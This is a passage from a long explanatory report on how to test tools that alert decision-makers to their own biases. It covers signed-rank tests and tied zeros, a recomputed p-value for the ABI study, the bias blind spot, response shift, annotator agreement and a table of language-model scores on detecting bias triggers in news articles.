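Under Wilcoxon's rule, the two-sided p-value is the same whether 2 or 22 patients were unaffected, but under Pratt's it gets smaller as the number of unaffected patients grows. Dey and colleagues conclude that the choice of rule depends on the question. The unaffected patients are irrelevant if a researcher wants to know whether rises are more common than falls, but essential if the question is how the typical person responds.

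The University of Minnesota's *General Instructions* gives a more extreme example using the sign test, a simpler test that uses only the directions of the changes. In the original data, 21 of 25 differences are positive and the p-value is 0.00046. If the analyst drops the zeros, adding a million people with no difference does not change the p-value. The notes call this practice "honest cheating", but describe it as more acceptable in the signed-rank test, where symmetry already makes rises and falls equally likely under the null hypothesis.

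Questionnaire answers raise a different difficulty. "Disagree", "neutral" and "agree" have an order, but nobody knows whether the step from "disagree" to "neutral" is as big as the step from "neutral" to "agree". Statisticians call such data ordinal. The signed-rank test ranks changes by size, so it requires the sizes of these steps to be comparable. Peres cites a textbook's warning that this requirement is often unrealistic, because on a pain scale the test treats the difference between 4 and 5 as equal to the difference between 8 and 9.

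The same doubt applies to ratings of a bias. Suppose one manager goes from 2 to 4 and another goes from 10 to 9. The test gives the first change the higher rank. But leaving the top of the scale might reflect a much bigger change of mind than moving between two low scores, in which case the ranks are in the wrong order.

Textbooks disagree about whether the signed-rank test needs scores with equal steps between them. In Urbano's review, several recommend the test specifically for ordinal data, one requires equal steps, and another requires a scale somewhere in between. Assuming equal steps is perhaps tolerable for a 0 to 10 rating, since people tend to treat such numbers as roughly evenly spaced. The assumption is harder to defend for a five-point agreement scale, and a tester who has only that kind of answer is safer using the sign test or a model built for ordered answers.

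### Recomputing the ABI result

In the ABI experiment, eight of the 101 awareness scores went from 0 to 1 and the other 93 did not change, so the differences are eight +1s and 93 zeros.

The standard procedure drops the 93 pairs with no change. The other eight changes are the same size, so each gets the average of ranks 1 to 8, which is 4.5. The positive ranks sum to 36 and the negative ranks to 0. Because every rank is the same, the result depends only on how many scores rose and how many fell, which makes the test equivalent to the sign test. For a score with two levels, this is also the exact form of McNemar's test, which compares the number of people who switched from no to yes with the number who switched from yes to no.

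Only one of the 256 sign patterns has all eight changes as increases, so the one-sided p-value is 1/256, or 0.0039, which is the figure that Ramos and colleagues report. A one-sided test is consistent with their stated hypothesis that the alert improves awareness, but they do not say that the p-value is one-sided. The two-sided value is 0.0078. Pratt's rule would give the same two p-values, because the eight changes would still share a single rank.

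Both values are below 0.05, and the choice between them matters much less than the exclusion of the 93 people whose scores didn't change. The p-value would be the same if eight people out of eight had changed, or eight out of 10,000. The rank-biserial correlation is just as uninformative here, because it equals 1, its highest possible value, even though 92% of people had the same score after the alert.

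Another effect size, the probability of superiority, is the share of people who changed in the direction of interest. Its value can depend heavily on how the zeros, the people whose scores didn't change, are treated. Peres describes one version that leaves them out and another that counts half of them as improved, and cites advice to report both. For ABI, the first version gives 100% and the second gives 54%, where 50% would mean no effect. On the scale Peres cites, 54% is below the threshold for a small effect.

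The simplest summary is still the share of participants whose ratings changed, which was 8 of 101, or 7.9%. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard margin of error for a percentage, runs from about 4% to 15%. This interval accounts only for chance variation in who took part. The 7.9% would also include any drift in ratings unrelated to the alert.

### Why a score that cannot fall breaks the test

The figure of 1/256 is correct only if each of the eight people was as likely to move down as up. But everyone started at 0, the lowest possible score, so given that eight people changed, the probability that all eight moved up was 1.

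The p-value here therefore depends only on how many people reversed their ratings. Any five would have produced a significant result, with a one-sided p-value of 1/32, or about 0.03. Suppose the alert were useless but 5% of people reversed their ratings on being asked again. At least five of 101 would then do so about 57% of the time, so the test would give a false positive that often, when it should do so at most 5% of the time. If only 2% reversed their ratings, the false-positive rate would be about 5%.

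Dey and colleagues mention a similar case from a study of an AIDS drug. Some patients had no detectable amount of a marker in their blood before treatment, so their levels could only rise or stay the same. A zero change meant something different for them than for patients whose levels could have fallen. Dey and colleagues consider it a problem to include such zeros, but leaving them out does not change the fact that these patients' levels could not fall.

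A different statistical test would not fix the problem with the ABI data. McNemar's test is meaningful only if people can switch in both directions. If the participants who chose to cancel had given second ratings and four of them had switched the other way, the exact two-sided p-value would be 0.39, leaving no evidence of a net shift.

### Why power calculated afterwards adds nothing

Statistical power is the probability that a study will give a significant result if the true effect has a certain size. It helps researchers choose a sample size before a study. Ramos and colleagues instead report a power of 0.9933 for their finished experiment and take it as support for the result.

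They do not say how they calculated the power of 0.993. A calculation for a one-sided paired t-test gives this value if the average gain, 0.079, is divided by 0.192, the combined standard deviation of the before and after scores. (A standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from their average.) If they did this, it's a mistake, because a paired test depends on the standard deviation of the changes, which is 0.271. Using 0.271 gives a power of about 0.90.

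The corrected figure is no more useful. Power calculated after a study treats the observed effect as the true one, but that effect has already determined the p-value, so the calculation only restates the p-value on another scale. A study with a very small p-value will nearly always have high power, and one that narrowly misses significance will have mediocre power.

It also hides how uncertain the effect is. Suppose a researcher repeats the ABI experiment with 101 people and counts five or more movers as significant. If the true share of movers is 7.9%, the repeat will be significant about 91% of the time. If the true share is 4%, the low end of the Wilson interval, that falls to 38%, and at 15%, the high end, a significant result is almost certain. The data are compatible with all three shares, so a single figure of 0.99 gives false assurance, and the interval from 4% to 15% is more informative.

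### Which analysis fits which scores

Wilcoxon designed the test in 1945 to save arithmetic. Without ties, the ranks in any study are the whole numbers from 1 up, so everyone could use the same printed table. Computers now do the arithmetic, so a tester can choose an analysis to suit the question. The table in this section applies the main alternatives to the ten managers' scores.

| Method | When it fits | Two-sided p-value for the ten managers |
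| --- | --- | --- |
| Sign test | Only the direction of each change is trustworthy | 0.29 |
| McNemar's test | The score is yes or no, and people can switch both ways | Does not apply |
| Signed-rank test | Changes can be ranked by size and are roughly symmetric | 0.16 |
| Permutation test | Sizes are meaningful and the sample is small | 0.16 |
| Paired t-test | The average change matters and the sample is not tiny | 0.12 |
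| Ordinal mixed model | Answers are ordered, and each person gives several | Needs the original ratings |

The sign test discards the most information. It counts only six rises and two falls, so a fall of 1 point counts as much as a rise of 4. But it needs no assumption about the size of the steps on the scale. Both the sign test and the signed-rank test resist outliers, the sign test more so. If the manager who rose by 4 points had risen by 9, neither result would change.

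The paired t-test divides the average change by a measure of its uncertainty. The ten managers' average change is 1 point, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 2.3. The test uses the actual size of each change, so one unusual person can strongly affect the result. If the rise of 4 became a rise of 9, the average would increase to 1.5, but the p-value would also increase, from 0.12 to 0.15, because the changes would vary much more.

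The t-test can work even when scores are not normally distributed, despite a common objection that it can't. In practice, the averages from many repeats of the study would need to be roughly normally distributed, which becomes true for most kinds of data as the sample grows. The test is less safe with very few people. In Urbano's simulations with strong to extreme skew, its false-positive rate was 14% to 19% with five pairs and 7.5% to 10% with 50 pairs.

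The permutation test uses the same 256 sign patterns as the signed-rank test, but adds up the actual changes instead of their ranks. The managers' rises total 13 points and their falls total 3. Again, 42 of the 256 patterns are at least as lopsided as the observed one, so the p-value is 0.164. The test doesn't assume that the changes are normally distributed, but it does assume that they are symmetric around zero under the null hypothesis. Urbano notes that earlier studies of search systems found such tests reliable, but nobody has yet tested them under the same deliberate violations of their assumptions.

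A mixed model estimates a typical change while allowing each person to have their own starting level, so it can handle 20 managers who each rate six decisions without treating the 120 ratings as if they came from 120 managers. The ordinal version also estimates where the boundaries between answers lie, so it doesn't assume that all steps are equal. Mixed models need more data and more assumptions, create more opportunities for mistakes, and cannot recover information lost by scoring answers as 0 or 1.

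More broadly, Urbano advises building models that include several sources of variation instead of choosing between isolated tests. This is good advice for a tester of bias alerts who uses many decisions, because results can vary with both the people and the decision problems. It would be excessive when each person gives only one rating before the alert and one after. In that case, a paired t-test on the full difference between the ratings is a sensible default with 50 people or more, with the sign test as a check. For a yes-or-no score, the tester should use McNemar's test and make sure that answers can change in either direction.

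### What a report should state

A report should first give the number of people whose scores rose, fell and stayed the same, along with the number whose scores could have fallen. With these counts alone, a reader can redo a sign test or McNemar's test, and would have seen the problem with the ABI p-value at once. The report should then give an effect size in units that people understand, such as points on the scale or a percentage of everyone tested, with an interval around it.

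The p-value comes next, with the name of the test, whether it is one-sided or two-sided, whether it is exact or approximate, and how the researchers handled changes of zero. If they used the signed-rank test, they should also show the distribution of the changes so that readers can judge whether it is symmetric.

For the ten managers, a full report might read: "Six ratings rose, two fell and two did not change. The Hodges-Lehmann estimate, including the unchanged ratings, was a rise of 1 point (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5). An exact two-sided signed-rank test, excluding the unchanged ratings, gave p = 0.16."

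For ABI, the report might read, "Eight of 101 participants (7.9%, 95% Wilson interval 4% to 15%) moved from 0 to 1, and 93 did not change. We report no p-value because all participants started at 0, so no score could fall."

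## How can awareness of one's own bias be measured?

In the ABI experiment, Ramos and colleagues define awareness as conscious knowledge that specifies a preference for the best option, but their score records only which option a person rated higher. Someone who redoes the arithmetic and comes to prefer cancelling therefore counts as aware, even if they never noticed what had drawn them to the gamble, while someone who thinks "I'm chasing my losses, and I'd still continue" counts as unaware.

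A bias alert is supposed to make people aware in a stricter sense, so that they recognise that a bias influenced their own decision. Studies also use "awareness" for several easier things, and a tool can improve one of them without affecting the rest.

### Five things that studies call awareness

| Kind of awareness | Sample question | What a high score would not prove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowing that a bias exists | "What is the sunk-cost fallacy?" | That the person can spot it outside a textbook |
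| Spotting it in a described case | "A manager keeps funding a failing product because it has already cost R$2 million. Is anything wrong with this reasoning?" | That they would notice it in their own reasoning |
| Agreeing with an alert | "The system has identified that you prefer to seek risk. Do you agree?" | That they would have noticed without the alert, or would reject a false one |
| Recognising it unprompted in one's own decision | "What influenced your recommendation? List everything that mattered." | That the influence they name was the real one, or that they would now choose differently |
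| Predicting when one will be prone to it | "In which of your next ten project reviews will money already spent sway you?" | That they will do anything about it when the time comes |

Bias awareness training, as Fasolo and colleagues call it, ranges from short articles to educational videos and mainly teaches the first two. The agreement question takes the least effort to ask and is the easiest to pass. Most ABI participants, for example, accepted the alert's description, but few changed their ratings.

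Answers also depend on how general the question is. Ehrlinger, Gilovich and Ross (2005), in *Peering Into the Bias Blind Spot*, found that people are more willing to admit to a bias in general than in any specific instance. A manager may readily agree that past spending sometimes sways her, but deny that it swayed a particular decision. Because an alert concerns a particular decision, a tester who asks only the general question will overestimate how much bias people recognise in themselves when an alert appears.

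Experience doesn't seem to help people much in resisting bias or recognising it in themselves. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the listed price influenced them as heavily as it did the students. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement.

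The estate agent experiment is a good model for testing unprompted recognition, because the researchers controlled the influence and so could check what people said about it. A tester could do the same with sunk costs. Suppose 100 managers read that a project has already cost R$200,000, and another 100 read that it has cost R$20,000, with the same remaining cost and the same prospects. If 60 of the first group recommend continuing and 40 of the second do, the larger sum swayed at least 20 people in the first group, apart from chance differences between the groups. If five people in that group list past spending as an influence, at least 15 were swayed without saying so, though the method can't identify them.

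People may miss a bias in themselves even when they know what it looks like. In *People see more of their biases in algorithms* (2024), participants judged their own decisions and those of algorithms trained on their decisions, and saw more bias in the algorithms. According to Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*, this happened even when participants could earn a cash bonus for matching the judgement of another person who saw the same decisions. Participants were equally likely to see the influence of a defensible feature, such as star ratings, in both sets of decisions, so the result wasn't simply due to suspicion of algorithms. They were also more likely to correct the biased decisions when the researchers attributed them to an algorithm. If people score poorly on unprompted recognition, a tester could use this comparison to find out whether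 they lack the knowledge or don't apply it to themselves.

### The bias blind spot

The bias blind spot is the tendency to see bias in others more than in oneself. Pronin, Lin and Ross first demonstrated it in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), and a 2021 replication by Chandrashekar and colleagues found a gap of about one standard deviation between people's ratings of bias in themselves and in others.

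The usual explanation is that people use different evidence to judge their own bias and other people's. They search their own thoughts for signs of bias and find none, because most biases work unnoticed. They can't search anyone else's thoughts, so they judge other people by what they do.

In *Bias Blind Spot*, Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015) scored individuals on how much less biased they think they are than other people. The researchers wrote 27 questions, tested them on 172 people in the United States and kept 14. Each question describes a bias, avoiding words like "bias" or "error" where possible. Respondents rate how much they show it and how much the average American does, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). The score is the rating for the average American minus the rating for oneself, averaged over the 14 questions.

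The question closest to the ABI problem is about making irrational decisions to justify what one has already done, such as overpaying in a bidding war. Participants rated the average American 5.36 on this tendency and themselves 3.57. In later samples totalling 661 people, the average gap across all 14 biases was 1.48 points. By a fairly lenient statistical criterion, 85.2% of these people had a blind spot, and only one person clearly showed the reverse.

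If a sample resembles the population, its members can't all be right when they claim to be less biased than average, though any one of them may be. The blind spot scale doesn't identify which ones are right. When 100 of the participants also took six tests of decision-making skill, including one on sunk costs, their blind spot scores were almost unrelated to their test results.

The score may be more useful for predicting who will take advice. In another experiment, 178 people estimated the weights of 30 household objects, saw someone else's estimate and could then revise their own. On average, people with low blind spot scores moved 22% of the way towards the other person's estimate, and people with high scores moved 16%. Neither group moved far, which is a discouraging sign for bias alerts.

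Scopelliti and colleagues also tested a short training article on the fundamental attribution error, which is explaining people's behaviour by their character when the situation explains it better. Among 297 people, the article reduced the error less for those with high blind spot scores, and the researchers conclude that the blind spot can be a barrier to debiasing. But high scorers may have gained less partly because they had less to correct. In the regression results, each extra point on the blind spot score was associated with about 14% fewer errors among people who read an unrelated article, while the number of errors among trained people did not vary with the score.

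The blind spot is easy to reproduce, but its size depends on whom people compare themselves with. In *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022), Mandel, Collins and colleagues gave each of 653 Canadians and Americans half of the same 14 questions and asked them to compare themselves with the average survey respondent. The gap was 0.53 points, about a third of the earlier figure. *Everyone I Don't Like Is Biased* (2026) reports that people rated themselves as less biased than the average respondent or someone they disliked, but not less biased than someone they knew and liked. If a company asks managers to compare themselves with "your colleagues", their answers may therefore reflect how well they get on with those colleagues.

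Mandel and colleagues also suspect that the wording creates part of the effect. Each question starts by stating that people show a certain tendency, so respondents who then rate others highly may just be accepting what the researcher said. The statement is less likely to raise their self-ratings, since "people do this" doesn't imply "I do this". Consistent with this, 74% of participants gave others an average rating above the midpoint of the scale, while only 50% gave themselves one. There was less support for the standard explanation, that people rate themselves by introspection. Participants in a second experiment said they relied more on how people generally behave than on anyone's inner thoughts, even when rating themselves.

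The main drawback of using a blind spot score to test bias alerts is that it measures the difference between how biased people rate others and how biased they rate themselves. If an alert persuades managers that everyone is more biased than they had thought, both ratings may rise by a point and the score will not change, although the managers now admit to more bias. The score can also improve because people now rate others as less biased. Testers who use the scale should report the two ratings separately.

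### When the alert changes what "aware" means

Self-ratings can also fall in before-and-after tests when awareness improves. Suppose a manager gives herself 7 out of 10 for noticing how past spending influences her decisions. An alert then shows her an influence she had missed. She now understands better what noticing would involve, so she lowers her rating to 5, even though she is probably more aware than before.

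Researchers call this response shift. *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, a study of how patients rate their quality of life, defines it as a change in a person's internal standards, values or idea of what they are rating. It can happen in any training that shows people how much they don't know. *Communication skills training and the conceptual structure of empathy among medical students* gives the example of students who might rate their own empathy lower because a practical exam has shown them how much they could improve.

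A control group does not solve the problem. *University students experience the COVID-19 induced shift to remote instruction* cites work by Howard and colleagues that treats response shift as a threat to randomised trials too. If only the people who see the alert change the standards they use to rate themselves, the two groups' final ratings are no longer comparable.

The common remedy is a retrospective, or "then", rating. Right after the second rating, the tester asks the manager to rate her earlier self again by her present standards. Suppose she answers 3. *Increased Effect Sizes in a Mindfulness- and Yoga-Based Intervention* calculates the response shift as the first rating minus the "then" rating, here 7 − 3 = 4 points. Her improvement is the second rating minus the "then" rating, or 5 − 3 = 2 points, whereas the ordinary comparison of the first and second ratings showed a loss of 2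 points.

But the manager has to remember what she was like before. *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change*, a study of older hospital patients, concludes that faulty recall is likely to affect such ratings. People also tend to assume they must have learned something, and they may rate their earlier selves lower so that they appear to have improved. The title of the quality-of-life study describes the method as replacing one set of biases with another.

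"Then" ratings are an especially doubtful remedy when testing bias alerts, because the alert has just told the manager that she was unaware, and a low rating may only reflect that message. If testers use "then" ratings at all, they should also collect them from people who saw no alert, and always keep the first rating. Measures that don't ask people to rate their own awareness, such as counts of what they chose, are safer because a shift in people's standards can't distort them.

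### How consistently the measures rank people

A measure is reliable if it ranks people in much the same order each time. Researchers often check this by testing the same people again some days later. For the blind spot scale, the correlation between two sittings eight days apart was 0.80. Researchers can also check a test's internal consistency, which is near 0 if the questions have nothing in common and near 1 if they all rank people alike. They usually want at least 0.70, and the blind spot scale has 0.86.

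Tests of actual bias are often less reliable. Among the skill tests that Scopelliti and colleagues used, the ten questions on sunk costs had an internal consistency of only 0.40. According to the Spearman-Brown formula, if one question has reliability r, then k equally good questions have a reliability of k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r). For ten questions to reach 0.40, r must be about 0.06, so knowing who fell for one sunk-cost question would barely help predict who will fall for the next. Reaching 0.70 would take 35 such questions.

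*Measuring Individual Differences in Decision Biases* found great inconsistency when researchers measure each bias with a single question. It also found that different versions of a task do not seem to measure the same thing, in which case adding questions would help less than the formula suggests. Reliable tests are still possible, since the nine questions on the fundamental attribution error reached a reliability of 0.80 and a 34-question test of overconfidence reached 0.89. *The heuristics-and-biases inventory* lists existing tasks for 41 biases that testers can build on, with the number of questions and any reported reliability.

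Some biases can't be measured from a single answer. Anchoring, for example, is measured by comparing the estimates of people who saw a low number with those of people who saw a high one, so one person's estimate doesn't show how far the number moved it. Mandel and colleagues made this kind of comparison with 404 people, using two versions of each of six bias tasks. Blind spots were unrelated to actual bias on five of the tasks, and on the sixth, people with larger blind spots were slightly less biased. But with only one question per bias, the tasks were unlikely to rank people well enough to reveal a modest relationship.

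A task that ranks people badly can still show a large average effect, because if nearly everyone makes the same mistake, there is little difference between people to measure. In *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, which tested 157 people on eight biases, the sunk-cost task produced the largest effect, at 2.76 standard deviations. A tester can therefore use an unreliable task with a large sample to find out whether alerts reduce a group's average bias, but a trainer can't use one to certify that a particular manager has improved.

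Scoring a 0 to 10 rating as 0 or 1 makes the problem worse. If the full scores follow a bell curve, splitting them at the middle loses over a third of the information, so a tester needs about 157 people to match the precision of 100 with full scores. An uneven split loses more, and with 8% of people on one side, as in the ABI results after the alert, the tester needs about 340.

Familiar questions can also distort the results. The Cognitive Reflection Test has three questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. Scopelliti and colleagues recruited from a website where many people had seen these questions before, so they added nine less common ones. Participants got 43% of the old questions right and 26% of the new ones. The new questions may be harder, but already knowing the old answers would produce the same pattern. A bias alert gives away the answer much more directly by explaining what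 is wrong with the choice a person has just made, so asking about that choice again mostly tests whether they read the explanation.

### Feeling alert without deciding better

Recent experiments with AI show why people's own reports are not enough to measure their awareness of bias. Requarth describes a study published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, in which people wrote essays on contested issues, such as the death penalty, while a program offered biased suggestions for completing their sentences. Their attitudes shifted towards the suggestions, yet most of them called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. Warning them beforehand or debriefing them afterwards made no difference.

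If the researchers had asked the warned participants whether AI suggestions can be biased, nearly all would presumably have said yes, and the warning would have seemed successful on a knowledge test. However, the warning was general, and an alert about one particular decision might work better. There is also no agreed standard for judging attitudes to the death penalty, so the study shows that people were influenced without noticing, but not that they made worse decisions.

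Confidence is also a poor guide to awareness of one's own bias. In a 2025 study that Requarth also cites, people used ChatGPT to answer law school admission questions. Those who knew more about AI were more confident about their answers but judged their own performance less accurately.

### A small set of measures

Four measures cover most of what a tester needs, and none of them asks people to rate their own awareness.

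| Measure | What the person does | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual choice | Makes a recommendation and, after any alert, confirms or changes it | Share of final recommendations that are better by the stated standard |
| Confidence against accuracy | Gives the chance, from 50% to 100%, that the option they chose has the higher expected value | Average confidence minus the share of correct choices |
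| Unprompted recognition | Lists in their own words what influenced the recommendation | Share who name the influence that the tester planted |
| New case | Decides about a different project, without the tool | Share of correct choices, including cases where continuing is right |

The confidence measure needs several decisions per person. Suppose a group of managers is 80% confident on average and gets 70% of its choices right, so it is overconfident by 10 points. After a month of alerts, its confidence has risen to 90% but it still gets 70% right, so its overconfidence has doubled to 20 points.

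The order of the questions matters because each one can hint at the answer to the next. The choice and the confidence rating should come first, then the open question about influences. Once an alert has appeared, nobody can give an unprompted answer about that decision, so the tester has to ask the open question again after the new case. Two readers who don't know which people saw the alert should score the answers separately, because one may read "we've come too far to stop" as a clear mention of past spending and the other as a figure of speech. If the company also wants to know whether managers agree with the alerts, it can ask them at the end, where the question can't influence other answers.

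## How can a tester tell whether a flagged decision was really biased?

The ABI tool gives the same alert to an employee who can't bear a sure loss, one who has a considered preference for risk, and one who has information the program lacks. A tester who sees only the choice can't tell these employees apart either.

Ramos and colleagues say they use expected value for simplicity and acknowledge that it ignores risk preferences. They cite a textbook definition in which a rational decision depends on the decision-maker's own values and risk preferences. By that definition, the participants who defended their choice as entrepreneurial may have been rational.

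Suppose the company's bank will call in its loan if the project loses more than R$180,000. Cancelling loses R$200,000, so the bank would call in the loan, while continuing gives a 10% chance of avoiding that. An owner who mainly wants the company to survive should continue, even though the expected loss is R$25,000 larger.

A test can also label caution as bias. In one example from *The Bias is in the Details*, a player chooses between a sure 100 coins and a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 coins on average, so the test scores taking the sure 100 as biased. But a cautious person's choice of the 100 can be consistent with expected utility theory, which weights outcomes by how much the person values them.

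Expected value is a better standard for choices that an organisation makes many times than for one-off choices. *The rationality wars* (Gigerenzer, 2024) describes a bet on a coin toss that wins $2,000 or loses $1,000. People may reasonably refuse to play once but agree to play 100 times, because a single bet loses money half the time, while a series of 100 loses money less than once in 2,000 times. A company therefore has good reason to hold its employees to expected value if it has hundreds of similar projects, but less reason if it has only one.

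A tester can partly separate bias from an appetite for risk or inside knowledge by asking questions before any alert appears. The tester can ask the decision-maker what they know that the figures leave out, and ask whoever answers for the company's losses how much risk is acceptable. The tester can also describe the same gamble without the money already spent. Someone with a real appetite for risk should still take it. If they gamble only when cancelling looks like a loss, their preference is harder to defend.

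### The dispute over what counts as a bias

Some psychologists think researchers call too many things biases. In *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, Gigerenzer (2018) argues that behavioural economists have a "bias bias", a tendency to see systematic errors where there is only random error or no verifiable error at all. He accepts that people make mistakes but objects to the standards researchers use to identify them.

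Framing, the effect of wording on choice, is one of Gigerenzer's main examples. A surgeon can tell a patient that 90% of people are alive five years after an operation, or that 10% are dead. The two statements are logically equivalent, but more patients agree to the operation after hearing the first. Gigerenzer points out that patients also need to know how many people survive without the operation, which neither statement gives. In experiments where few patients survived without surgery, 80% to 94% of speakers chose the "survival" wording, so a patient who hears that wording as a recommendation is picking up real information.

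He makes a similar argument about a problem in which a disease threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone. Most people prefer the certain option when the problem describes lives saved, and the gamble when it describes deaths. The description of the certain option is incomplete in both versions, because it mentions only the 200 people saved or only the 400 who die. When researchers stated both numbers, the effect of the wording disappeared in one study after another. Prospect theory, the basis of ABI's explanations, predicts the original effect but not its disappearance.

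The choice of test questions can also create an apparent bias. Asked whether New York or Rome is further south, many people wrongly choose Rome because it is warmer. Temperature is usually a good guide to latitude, but these two cities are an exception. Gigerenzer cites an analysis of 130 studies in which average confidence exceeded accuracy when researchers had selected the questions, but hardly at all when the questions were a representative sample. A tester should therefore draw test cases from the company's ordinary decisions instead of choosing cases likely to mislead people.

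His broadest objection is that expected value requires a complete list of outcomes and their probabilities. Roulette meets this requirement, but a product launch does not. Ramos and colleagues limit ABI to risks that someone can measure or estimate, yet they also say that decisions to continue or cancel a project involve uncertain and changing information. If the 90% chance of failure is only a guess, a manager who distrusts it isn't necessarily biased.

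In *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, Kahneman and Tversky (1996) replied to an earlier version of this critique. Gigerenzer had argued that nobody can call judgements about the probability of one-off events wrong, because statisticians disagree about whether such events have probabilities at all. Kahneman and Tversky answered that this objection applied to only two of the twelve biases in their best-known article. They had often compared judgements with measured facts, for example in showing that an arbitrary number shifted people's estimates of how many African countries belonged to the United Nations.

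They also denied that errors vanish when people learn from experience. In one experiment they cite, participants diagnosed 250 patients with one of two diseases and received feedback each time. One disease was three times as common as the other, but when participants later estimated how often each symptom indicated the rare disease, they answered as if both diseases were equally common.

The two sides also disagree about how much harm the errors do. Gigerenzer and two colleagues searched the literature, including more than 1,000 studies of one type of inconsistent preference, and found little evidence that such inconsistencies make people poorer, less healthy or less happy. He adds that a lack of evidence of harm is not evidence that there is none. In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, a blog post on the 1996 exchange, Collins sympathises with Gigerenzer's approach but much less with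 his attempt to refute the other side's findings.

A tester probably cannot treat all alerts alike. If an arbitrary number pulls a sales forecast away from the true figure, people can agree that something went wrong. It is much more debatable whether a risky choice was biased when the probabilities were guesses. The company should state the standard behind each type of alert and ask its decision-makers beforehand whether they accept it, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did with rules for choosing between lotteries.

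### Biases that a single answer cannot show

Even with an agreed standard, a tester may not be able to tell whether an individual decision was biased. As with anchoring, researchers can't detect framing or status quo bias (the preference for whatever option is already in place) from one answer. They have to compare groups who saw different versions of a problem.

Pilli and Nallur tested 1,648 people. Each person talked to a chatbot and then answered one version of one of six choice problems. In a variant of the disease problem, the wording had a large effect after a mentally demanding conversation, equivalent to a shift from 50% to 83% of people choosing an option. After a simple conversation, the effect was equivalent to a shift from 50% to 60% and was not statistically significant.

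Suppose a tool flags everyone who chooses the option that the wording favours. With the larger effect, 83 of every 100 people choose that option, but 50 would have chosen it anyway. If the wording put nobody off, it swayed the other 33, so the flag is correct for 40% of the people who get it, and nobody can tell which ones. With the smaller effect, the flag is correct for 10 of 60 people, or 17%.

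A difference between groups shows that something influenced people, but not that it misled them. In another of Pilli and Nallur's problems, people chose between a car and public transport, and some saw a message about sustainability. Those who saw the message may be more likely to choose public transport because it reminded them of a good reason to do so.

To test one person for bias, a tester can give them both versions of several problems, leaving some weeks between versions, and count how often their answers shift in the direction the wording favours. A single reversal is little evidence of bias, because people often change their answers even when the question is identical.

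### Why half of a tool's alerts can be wrong

Suppose the standard is clear and someone knows whether each decision is biased. Of 1,000 decisions, 200 are biased. The tool flags 80% of the biased decisions and wrongly flags 20% of the rest.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biased decisions | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Sound decisions | 160 | 640 | 800 |
| Total | 320 | 680 | 1,000 |

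Sensitivity is the share of biased decisions that the tool flags, here 160 of 200, or 80%. Specificity is the share of sound decisions that it does not flag, here 640 of 800, also 80%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 160 of 320, or 50%. Half the flags are wrong even though sensitivity and specificity are both 80%, because sound decisions outnumber biased ones by four to one.

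Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, depends heavily on the base rate, the share of decisions that are biased. For example, a tool might flag 80% of biased decisions and 20% of unbiased ones. If 50 of 1,000 decisions were biased, it would raise 40 correct alerts and 190 false ones, a precision of 17%. If 500 were biased, its precision would be 80%. A supplier who uses a test set in which half the decisions are biased may therefore report a higher precision than the buyer will get.

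Overall accuracy, the share of decisions that the tool classifies correctly, is even less informative. It is 80% in the table, but a program that never raised an alert would also classify 800 of the 1,000 decisions correctly.

Raising specificity often improves precision more than raising sensitivity does. If the tool cleared 95% of sound decisions instead of 80%, false alerts would fall from 160 to 40 and precision would rise to 80%. If it caught every biased decision but its specificity stayed the same, precision would rise only to 56%.

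People find this arithmetic difficult when the figures are given as percentages. Gigerenzer reports that only 21% of 160 gynaecologists could work out the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram had breast cancer. After they learned to convert the percentages into counts of people, 87% could. Anyone who reports a bias detector's accuracy to managers should give counts, as in the table.

### How far do people agree?

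In practice nobody knows the truth about every decision, so testers rely on human judgement. They ask at least two people to label the same cases and check how often the labels match. Some matches occur by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two readers each mark half of 100 memos as biased. If they chose at random, they would agree on about 50. If they agree on 85, kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.70.

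Kappa can be low when a bias is rare, even if annotators agree on most cases. Fettach and De Bie (2026), in *BAIT*, had two trained annotators check 50 news articles for nine kinds of bias trigger, which are passages likely to set off a bias in the reader. One annotator found the bandwagon effect, which makes a claim persuasive because it is popular, in three articles, and the other in four. They agreed on 45 of the 50 articles, or 90%. But two people who each mark so few articles would agree on 87% by chance, so kappa is only (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or 0.23.

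Across the nine triggers, the average kappa was 0.53, which Fettach and De Bie call moderate. Some disagreements came from different thresholds. One annotator found negativity bias, an excessive weight on bad news, in 24 articles, and the other found it in 11. Two managers reviewing the same memo may also differ in this way, with one calling an argument biased and the other calling it only one-sided. If so, the tool's measured precision will depend on which manager's judgment the tester uses.

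### How well do language models find bias in text?

Fettach and De Bie tested six language models against labels that a third person had settled after reviewing the two annotators' work. The models had to identify which triggers each article contained and mark the passages responsible. Their F1 scores combine precision and sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1. The tool in the table of 1,000 decisions would score 0.62.

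| Model | Naming triggers, no examples | Naming triggers, ten examples | Marking passages, no examples | Marking passages, ten examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
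| One annotator against the other | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

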